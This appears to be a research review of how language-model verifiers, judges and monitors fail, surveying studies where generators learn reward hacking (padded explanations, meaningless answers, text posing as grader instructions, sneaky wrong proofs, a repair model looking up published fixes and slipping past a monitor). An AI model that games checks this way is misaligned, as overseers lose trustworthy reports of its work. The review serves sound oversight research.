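A generator can learn to trigger a verifier's systematic errors but not its random ones, though random errors still do some harm. Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths and randomly reversed some of the verifier's verdicts. More errors generally meant lower final accuracy, and sampling up to four times as many answers per problem did not close the gap. Rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones. The larger model's fitted accuracy curve peaks where the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers, but with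 one run per setting this peak may be noise.

Checker errors triggered by a specific feature of a response can do far more damage than random errors. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers altered an arithmetic checker to accept any response containing a certain keyword. The generator trained against it solved 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Another group reversed the rewards on a random 40% of maths questions, and accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use.

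Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoid relying on a fallible trusted grader by choosing a task with an exact score. Rules allow or block an action depending on features such as the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter model explains each decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision and score the explanation exactly.

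One flawed verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. In a test before training, it scored the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time. During training, the generator learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. Training with the flawed verifier did worse than training with the exact one in all ten replications, by varying amounts.

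Two other verifiers had almost the same static error. The first ignored irrelevant features in a different way and ranked the worse explanation higher 13.2% of the time. The second made random mistakes about which features an explanation cited and had an error rate of 14.3%, so a static comparison would have rated the first slightly higher. But the generator trained against the first learned to pad its answers, and that verifier's final score was 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. The second verifier's random mistakes only weakened the learning signal.

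### A more accurate verifier that trained worse

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar reversal with verifiers that compare a maths answer with a reference. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reviewed those the program rejected. Fine-tuning this model to verify answers improved its static results. Of the answers the program rejected, the model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

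They then trained a 7-billion-parameter generator against each version of the verifier, with GPT-4o as the trusted grader. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier jumped while GPT-4o's score fell steeply, because the generator had learned to submit meaningless text. At its best checkpoint before the collapse, this generator averaged 55.6% on six maths benchmarks. The runs with the original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and with the rules alone reached 57.3% and 55.0%, and neither showed reward hacking.

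The original model also had serious flaws. In a separate test, it accepted several kinds of meaningless answer more than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that their generator was too weak to exploit these flaws. If so, predicting the outcome requires knowing both the verifier's flaws and what the generator tends to write.

### Which flaws a generator finds

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the generator and seven judges that compare answers with a reference. Six of the judges had measured balanced accuracies between 0.93 and 0.99 on the generator's answers. The trusted grader was a hidden rule-based checker, which agreed with a human audit on 195 of 200 responses.

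The study covers 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as nonsense, unsupported claims to be correct, and text that poses as an instruction to the grader. The generator almost never produced these on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. Before each run, they calculated a pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the generator writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

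With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2.13% of answers and gets past the judge 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.3 rewarded answers per step. A pattern that gets past the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.59% of answers has an exposure of 1.4. When both were present, the generator exploited the first pattern earlier, although the second got past the judge at a higher rate.

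In 12 of the 36 main runs, the generator came to rely on at least one pattern. The table compares four ways of predicting which. The AUROC figures cover the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked top (of 12 runs) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 | 0.937 |
| How often the generator writes it | 2 | 0.847 |
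| Judge's static accuracy | – | 0.379 |

Static accuracy has a single value for each judge and set of problems, so it can't distinguish between patterns in the same run, which makes the last comparison somewhat unfair. But it didn't identify the vulnerable judges either. Two of the judges were Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier and the model it came from. The fine-tuned verifier had higher static accuracy on hard problems (0.979 versus 0.933), but the generator exploited it in all three runs and the original model in one.

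Blocking one pattern did little to stop the generator from exploiting the verifier. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, and the generator still found a pattern to exploit in every run. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the generator had exploited first in the original run. Another pattern then took over, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

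Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because of how the training algorithm assigns credit. It samples eight answers to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer gets a boost of

√[7(1 − q) / (8q)].

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, for a boost of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, for a boost of 0.7. A worthless answer that gets past the judge gets a larger boost when the generator can rarely earn the reward by solving the problem. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may explain some of the difference.

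### A half-billion-parameter judge that held up

The smallest judge, xVerify, has half a billion parameters and a static accuracy of 0.985. The generator never exploited it in six runs, but three of those runs used easy problems, where no judge failed, so the runs alone are weak evidence. The test before training is stronger evidence, because xVerify accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. Even a pattern that made up 4% of answers would therefore have had an exposure of only 0.04. In the main runs, the generator exploited only patterns with an exposure of at least 1.92.

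Larger judges were not always better at rejecting trivial answers. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted one such answer on 84.7% of problems, while a 27-billion-parameter model from a later version accepted no trivial answer on more than 1.5%. Huang and colleagues found that a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in maths accepted meaningless answers 12.0% of the time on average, ten times as often as a general model of the same size.

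Huang and colleagues also trained a generator against a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and accuracy on a hard maths competition kept rising until training ended. This is expected if comparing an answer with a reference takes little capability. It doesn't show that a model this small could check a solution without a reference.

Both versions of xVerify give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer can more easily mislead a verifier that writes out its reasoning. No experiment has isolated this cause, since the verifiers also differ in their training. Removing the reasoning would also harm verifiers that need it, which included most of the models in the shell game.

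### Weak and strong verifiers on open-ended answers

Medical and scientific questions often have no single reference answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and a verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator against a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both verifiers with a trusted panel of three frontier models. On fixed answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

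Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to mark as met, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise could be a side effect of slower learning, because false credits make up more of the new credits once the generator meets most of the criteria it can. But the generator trained against the weak verifier also got worse on a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, its score kept improving.

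The weak verifier wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake about one seventh as often. This suggests that grading against a rubric takes more capability than matching a reference, although the two verifiers also differ in training. Training a generator against GPT-OSS-20B, which this study did not do, would be informative because that model agreed with the panel on fixed answers about as often as the 120-billion-parameter model did (90% to 91%).

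A better verifier can't correct an incomplete rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred answers from the generator trained with the strong verifier, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained generator's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. The verifier mostly applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria left out things that matter.

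### Small verifiers trained on deceptive solutions

Training that finds a verifier's flaws can also supply examples for fixing them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They reward a large model, the prover, for convincing a small verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong ones when it plays the "sneaky" role. In each round, they train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, half of them wrong, using the problems' known answers to label them. They then train the prover against the new verifier.

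The verifiers became harder to fool over the five rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new sneaky provers and counting the training steps needed to find an exploit. After the first round, no prover found an exploit within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained exploitable until the last round. Early wrong solutions that fooled the verifiers often had several obvious errors, while later ones might have a single mistake in translating words into an equation.

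The method failed at two verifier sizes. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover similar to it can more easily anticipate its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case.

People also judged solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Training the prover only for correct final answers made its solutions harder for people to judge. In the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a shortfall known as the "legibility tax".

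People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the same rounds. The pilot study had design flaws, but this result points to a risk that training that makes honest solutions clearer could also make dishonest ones more convincing. The results also complicate the idea that the difficulty of checking sets a fixed limit, because the capability needed to check a solution depends partly on how the generator writes it, which training can change.

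Shortcuts can also arise within the game. Under a different reward rule, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to succeed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had come to write in different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

### Whether a fixed verifier can last

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba argues that no fixed reward stays effective as generators improve. The team reasons that people can't fully specify what they want, so every test, rubric or reward model only approximates it, and training pushes the generator towards the places where the approximation fails. Even without such failures, a verifier stops being useful once the generator passes all its checks. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the generator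 improves.

Its main evidence comes from training a model to repair software, with a set of tests as the verifier. The tests show whether the repaired program works, but not how the model arrived at the repair. In 4.3% of attempts the model searched for the published solution, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team added a monitor that penalised such behaviour, and updated its list of forbidden patterns as new ones appeared. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

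| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no forbidden behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests using forbidden behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better on the tests alone. However, the monitor both shaped the training and defined which successes counted as clean, so the model trained with it may partly have learned to break the rules in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. An independent audit of the repairs the monitor counted as clean would show how much of the 20-point gain is real.

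The argument is persuasive for software repair, where the tests cover only part of what a user wants, but it is too strong as a claim about every fixed reward. A program that checks each link in a proposed Hamiltonian cycle will never accept a false one, however capable the generator becomes. The generator learns nothing more from such a verifier once every answer passes, but the verdicts remain correct. The team's examples show that particular verifiers failed, and its general conclusion applies to tasks for which nobody can write a complete check.

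### What exploitation and survival can show

A successful exploit proves that a verifier has a flaw, but not that the task is hard to check. The wrong answers the verifier accepts help show whether difficulty is the cause. When a large judge accepts a meaningless answer that a half-billion-parameter judge rejects, checking that answer can't require a large model. When the only wrong solutions a verifier accepts have one subtle mistake, and more capable verifiers catch it, a lack of capability is a better explanation. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers moved from the first kind of failure towards the second as training removed the obvious flaws.

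When a generator fails to exploit a verifier during training, that is evidence only about the search carried out in that training run. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model was not exploited in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but a generator exploited it in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs after fine-tuning had made the relevant pattern more common. Some verifiers also go unexploited because differences in reward have become too rare to drive learning. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' verifiers checked only whether the generator stated the right decision, which it nearly always did. Almost every answer earned the same reward, so 137 of 150 training steps gave the generator no learning signal. The verifier ignored the quality of explanations entirely, but the generator did not learn to exploit this because doing so would not have raised its reward.

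Results from different studies are also hard to compare. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that no shared benchmark keeps the candidate answers fixed and scores how exploitable each verifier is. Results depend heavily on how many answers are sampled. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs sampled 76,800. A pattern that a generator writes once in a million answers would have had about a 7% chance of appearing at least once in such a run, if training left its frequency unchanged, and would appear about 100 times in a run of 100 million answers.

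## What the two readings imply for scalable oversight

The online essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central case for scalable oversight is an AI that takes a great many actions, not one whose actions no human could ever understand, as people often describe it. A person could judge any one of these actions given enough time, but nobody has enough time to judge them all that way. Developers therefore have to limit the effort spent on each action, which limits how subtle a problem they can catch. On this view, better oversight means catching more errors with the same effort.

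Small verifiers suit scalable oversight because they are cheap and fast, and speed matters when an agent has to wait for approval before acting. The developer uses the verifier's benchmark score to estimate how many errors will get through. If the score comes from shortcuts, the developer will spend too little on checking. A developer who distrusts the score when the task really is easy will waste money on large verifiers that catch no more errors.

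The case for a small verifier is weaker if training needs few verdicts. The essay raises the possibility that larger models learn more from each label. If they do, the best plan might be to buy fewer labels and pay much more for each.

### The cost of a misread ceiling

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. A verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones, and its benchmark score suggests that it rejects 95% of the wrong ones. But the wrong answers in the benchmark were easy to spot, and the verifier rejects only 60% in actual use.

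| | As the benchmark suggests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 | 400 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 0.6% | 4.5% |

A true-negative rate of 60% is not extremely low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on LLM judges of customer-service agents, cites earlier work that found rates below 25%.

The developer could have experts recheck a random sample of the 8,950 accepted outputs. If the experts never make a mistake, they must find 350 of the 400 errors to get back to 50, which means rechecking 87.5% of the accepted outputs, or about 7,830. The verifier then saves them only about 2,170 of the 10,000 checks they would make without it.

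Finding the problem takes much less work than fixing it this way. In a random audit of 200 accepted outputs, experts would find about nine errors on average if the true-negative rate is 60% and about one if it is 95%. They would find five or more about 94% of the time at the 60% rate and less than 1% of the time at the 95% rate.

The opposite mistake wastes money. If the small verifier really does reject 95% of wrong outputs, replacing it with one that costs 50 times as much and has the same error rates would still let 5% of them through.

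### Sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger check

Many systems combine a cheap check with an expensive one. In a cascade, the cheap check settles the clear cases and passes the rest on. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when to pass a case on. They assume at first that the weak verifier's score w is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Let a strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost A, and rejecting a correct answer cost R. The best policy takes the cheapest of the three options, with an expected cost of

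min{1, A(1 − w), R · w}.

If A is 20 and R is 5, the system should reject answers that score below 0.2, accept those above 0.95 and send the rest to the strong verifier. How much this reduces use of the strong verifier depends on how often the scores are close to 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. A verifier that gives every answer the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

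They tested the idea on small Sudoku puzzles, using a program that knew the solution as the strong verifier. Checking every step with the program solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The cascade solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, 46% fewer. Using the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%.

The saving was smaller on hard mathematics because the weak scores were less informative. Their AUROC fell from 0.88 on fairly easy problems to 0.74 on the hardest. On the hardest problems, the cascade reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while using the strong verifier every time reached 63.5% with 2.8. In both tests, the strong verifier checked answers against the right one, which human overseers often lack.

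Shortcuts are dangerous in a cascade because they produce confident mistakes. If a polished wrong answer scores 0.97, the system in the example accepts it without a strong check. Kiyani and colleagues guard against this with an algorithm that doesn't assume the weak verifier's scores are calibrated. It sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier and adjusts the two thresholds to keep both error rates near chosen targets. If the weak verifier is worse than its benchmark suggested, the algorithm relies on it less, which raises the developer's costs rather than the number of undetected errors. However, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, so errors could still be concentrated in one kind of problem.

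### Errors that a cascade cannot see

A cascade needs random strong checks to measure its own mistakes. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) built a cascade in which a 7-billion-parameter model answered school maths problems and GPT-4o-mini verified the answers without reference answers. A stronger model replaced the rejected answers, and the researchers trained the small model on these corrections.

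The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% when measured by the verifier, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the answer key, because the training made the small model worse. The two measurements differ because a verifier that has approved a wrong answer will usually approve it again when someone uses it to measure the error rate. This was a single training run, so the error rate may not follow the same path in another.

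GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a generator with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with other verifiers, so a cascade can become less reliable when a developer upgrades only the generator.

On hard maths problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of wrong answers, while GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, and each rejected answer needed an expensive replacement. Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a stronger verifier to remove the errors cancels the saving. Most of the replacement cost comes from the generator's mistakes, though. The generator was wrong on 39% of the problems, so even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39% of its answers. Of the 46 percentage points that GPT-4.1 rejected, about 37 were wrong answers and only about 9 were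 correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues compared two remedies in a simulation. Rejecting an answer if any of four verifiers objected cut the delivered error rate from 25% to 14%. Auditing a random 40% of the items and training on the results cut it only to 22%. The first remedy worked this well because the simulation made the verifiers' blind spots independent.

### Judges that share blind spots

Real judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of pairs of judges. A panel of n judges then carries about as much information as

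n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges.

Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

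Wrong labels could explain much of the correlation measured for the frontier models. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and accurate judges all disagree with them, while each judge also makes its own independent mistakes on another 4% of items. The measured correlation would be about 0.48 even though the judges share no real blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had little effect, but they tested only the open models, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly change the result.

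The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a small model can add information to a panel even if it is much less accurate. But adding small models didn't always improve the majority vote. On one benchmark, the vote of three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven models. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

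Shared errors also limit how much accuracy a cascade can gain. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much but were significantly more accurate in only a minority of comparisons. When one of the decision models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50% of the time. Cascades from a decision model to an LLM judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the thresholds were chosen using the labels.

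Some of these shared errors may be due to missing information. Many of the criteria were rating scales, and on most of them Jev and all the LLM judges gave lower marks than the human raters did. The raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the judges. Two baselines that didn't use the text of the answers also did well. On one set of chatbot replies, always giving the same rating agreed with the raters 60% of the time, and only one of the five judging models did better. On a set of long answers, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer did about as well as every judge. High agreement among judges on these sets is therefore weak evidence that they assessed the text of the answers well.

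Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer on 90% of calls. It accepts half the wrong answers on 70% of calls and the other half on 10%, for an average of 40%. A majority vote over many calls accepts every correct answer, but also every wrong answer that the judge accepts on 70% of calls. If half of all answers are correct, this share falls from 69% to 67%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that voting lowers the share when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. LLM judges met this condition on the maths benchmark MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on the science questions of GPQA.

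### A same-sized verifier from another family

When two models make different mistakes, the verifier may not need to be larger than the generator. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read each answer and measured how improbable it found the words. If p_t is the probability it gives to the t-th of T tokens, the signal is the perplexity

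exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p_t],

and a high value suggests an error. The verifier writes nothing, so this costs much less than a written verdict.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. A larger gap in accuracy between verifier and generator made no clear difference. The best result, 0.90, came from two 7-billion-parameter models of different families. On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended trivia questions, a more accurate verifier helped, with an average of 0.78 for pairs with a large accuracy gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A verifier that is missing the same facts as the generator rates the wrong answer as just as plausible.

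Models of the same size can differ in ability, however. In the best MMLU pair, the verifier answered 72% of the questions correctly and the generator 56%. The results show that a same-sized verifier can suffice for some knowledge questions. But every verifier in the study was at least as accurate as its generator, so the results don't cover a weak judge supervising a stronger model.

### Rejecting bad proofs without losing good ones

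When good answers are rare, the two kinds of error have very different costs. A verifier that screens proofs of open problems should almost never discard a valid one, because another may not come along. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore cap the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, and then look for the highest true-negative rate (TNR) within that cap. If a share p of the candidates is valid, the number that experts must review for each valid solution that gets through is

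1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p · TPR),

where TPR is the true-positive rate. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120b on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, with the cap at 5%. The last column applies the formula to a case where 1% of candidates are valid and the verifier keeps 95% of them.

| Method | Invalid solutions rejected | Reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 judgments on the whole solution | 38.4% | 65 |
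| Propose errors, then judge each one | 70.4% | 32 |
| The same, with training for the second stage | 89.6% | 12 |

More compute helped voting only up to a point. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the rejection rate at about 40% on the Putnam problems and 36% on a research-level set. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but they don't change that rate.

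In the second method, the model first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller parts of it, then judges repeatedly whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. With the same budget of about 128,000 tokens per solution, this method rejected 86% of the invalid Putnam solutions, while voting rejected 41%. The plateau in voting was therefore not caused by the difficulty of checking the solutions, since the same model did much better with the second method. The second method also levels off, because a bad proof still passes if the first stage never finds its real error.

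The gain from training is less certain. The valid Putnam solutions are official ones and the invalid ones come from language models, so a model trained on similar data could learn to recognise the source. Training added 19 points on the Putnam problems but only 4 on the research-level set, and it slightly lowered the result on Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the solutions. Separating the two jobs helps even without this cue, raising the rejection rate on Hard2Verify from 69% to 85%.

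Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds for these results on the test data, which favors every method. When they set the threshold on 100 other valid solutions, the two-stage method without training still rejected 78% of invalid Putnam solutions and 4% of valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions because no threshold met the 5% cap with enough confidence.

### Choosing the judge and the task in oversight experiments

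Researchers can't yet test oversight on work that no human can check, so they build a smaller version of the problem. In a "sandwiching" experiment, the AI system is more capable than the judge but less reliable than an expert, who supplies the right answers. If a method such as debate helps the judge get closer to the expert's answers, it might also help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

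This inference fails if the judge can already do the task. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judges debates about 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, with machine-written wrong answers. The paper reports that the judge was deliberately weaker than the debaters, but that cost and available research credits decided most other choices. Gorbett and Jana found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90% on GSM8K, so GPT-4o-mini can probably solve most of these problems without a debate. That leaves little room for any protocol to help, and a high score under debate may only show that the judge solved the problems itself.

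Shortcuts can also distort the comparison between protocols. If the wrong answers have a recognisable style, a judge that reads only the answers will do well. A debate in which the same model argues both sides could hide that style and make debate appear harmful. Debate can instead appear to help if debaters sound less sure when they defend a false answer.

Another common design hides information from the judge. In experiments with QuALITY, a set of reading questions, only the debaters see the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that the gap between debaters and judge should ideally come from several abilities, such as reasoning, creativity and knowledge, because future systems will probably surpass people in many ways at once. Judging is easier when the judge only needs to see a quotation from the story than when it can't follow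 the argument.

The choice of judge may matter as much as the task. According to that paper's title, weaker AI judges don't benefit from debate the way people do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for AI judges when their verdicts would serve as training rewards. Both findings may hold, since debate can help one judge on one task and not another. But an AI judge is not a safe substitute for a human one until someone has compared them on the same debates.

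*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful way to pick the pair. The researchers collected right and wrong solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, had experts mark or confirm the errors, and measured several models on each dataset. A good experiment needs reliable labels, a model that does badly enough to serve as the judge, and another that does clearly better without being perfect. On the curve with two flat parts, the judge should be on the rising part, where help can make a difference.

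Researchers can also use the marked errors to check whether a judge found the real fault. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but worse at naming the error. In the hardest test, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time and human programmers 26%, but the experts often disagreed, so some items may have no single right answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues warn that if no one checks whether judges found the real fault, an oversight method could succeed because judges use rules of thumb that stop working on harder problems.

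Such pairs go out of date quickly. In 2025, the best models already matched or beat estimated expert performance on most of these datasets. On the medical questions, one clinician working alone did much worse than almost all the models, so a single expert could no longer supply the right answers for that experiment.

### What to do under each reading

Each explanation of a ceiling calls for a different response, and acting on the wrong one has a different price.

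| Reading | Response | Cost if the reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is cheap | Keep the small verifier and audit a random sample of what it accepts | Errors get through until an audit finds them |
| Shortcuts | Repair the test, then score the verifiers again | The work of making new test items |
| Bad labels or missing information | Correct the labels; give the verifier documents, a database or a tool | Labelling and lookup costs |
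| Poor elicitation | Let the verifier reason, or separate finding errors from judging them | More tokens per verdict |
| Difficulty limit | Use a larger verifier or, if none is good enough, a protocol such as debate | A high price for checks that a small model could do |

Repairing the test usually comes first, because the other decisions rely on its scores. Even a few wrong labels can change those decisions. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions marked as valid were invalid. Under the original labels, a perfect verifier would have appeared to reject 12% of valid solutions and failed a 5% cap on such rejections.

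Giving a judge the information it lacks can help more than using a better model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a comparison in which the best judge without the source document had a balanced accuracy of 59%, while the worst judge with it reached 78%. A developer who saw only the scores from judges without the document might have concluded that the task was too hard for any of them.

A small labelled trial can also directly guide how to divide the budget. Iyengar uses one to estimate how often the generator is right and how often the verifier errs, then predicts the best split between generating more answers, using other generators and doing more checking. On new tasks, these plans came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

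### When a shortcut is good enough

A developer may reply that the reason for a correct verdict doesn't matter. The small verifier that Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained may rely partly on a pattern in its generator's output, such as hesitant wording, but a model that checks the science would cost more and might not choose better answers.

This reply is sound as long as the generator stays the same, nobody trains it against the verifier, and the questions resemble those in the test. The developer can confirm that the shortcut still works by auditing a few hundred accepted answers, but must repeat the audit with new answers after every update to the generator.

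Choosing among many answers also exploits the shortcut to some extent, even without training. A verifier that picks the most confidently worded of 100 answers will favour any wrong answer with unusually confident wording, so the audit should cover the answers it picks rather than a random sample of everything the generator writes.

Random audits are weakest at catching rare, serious errors. If one accepted output in 10,000 contains a hidden security hole, a random audit of 200 has only a 2% chance of including one. A verifier that relies on a shortcut learned from ordinary mistakes may miss it too, because a program with a deliberate hole can look just like good work.
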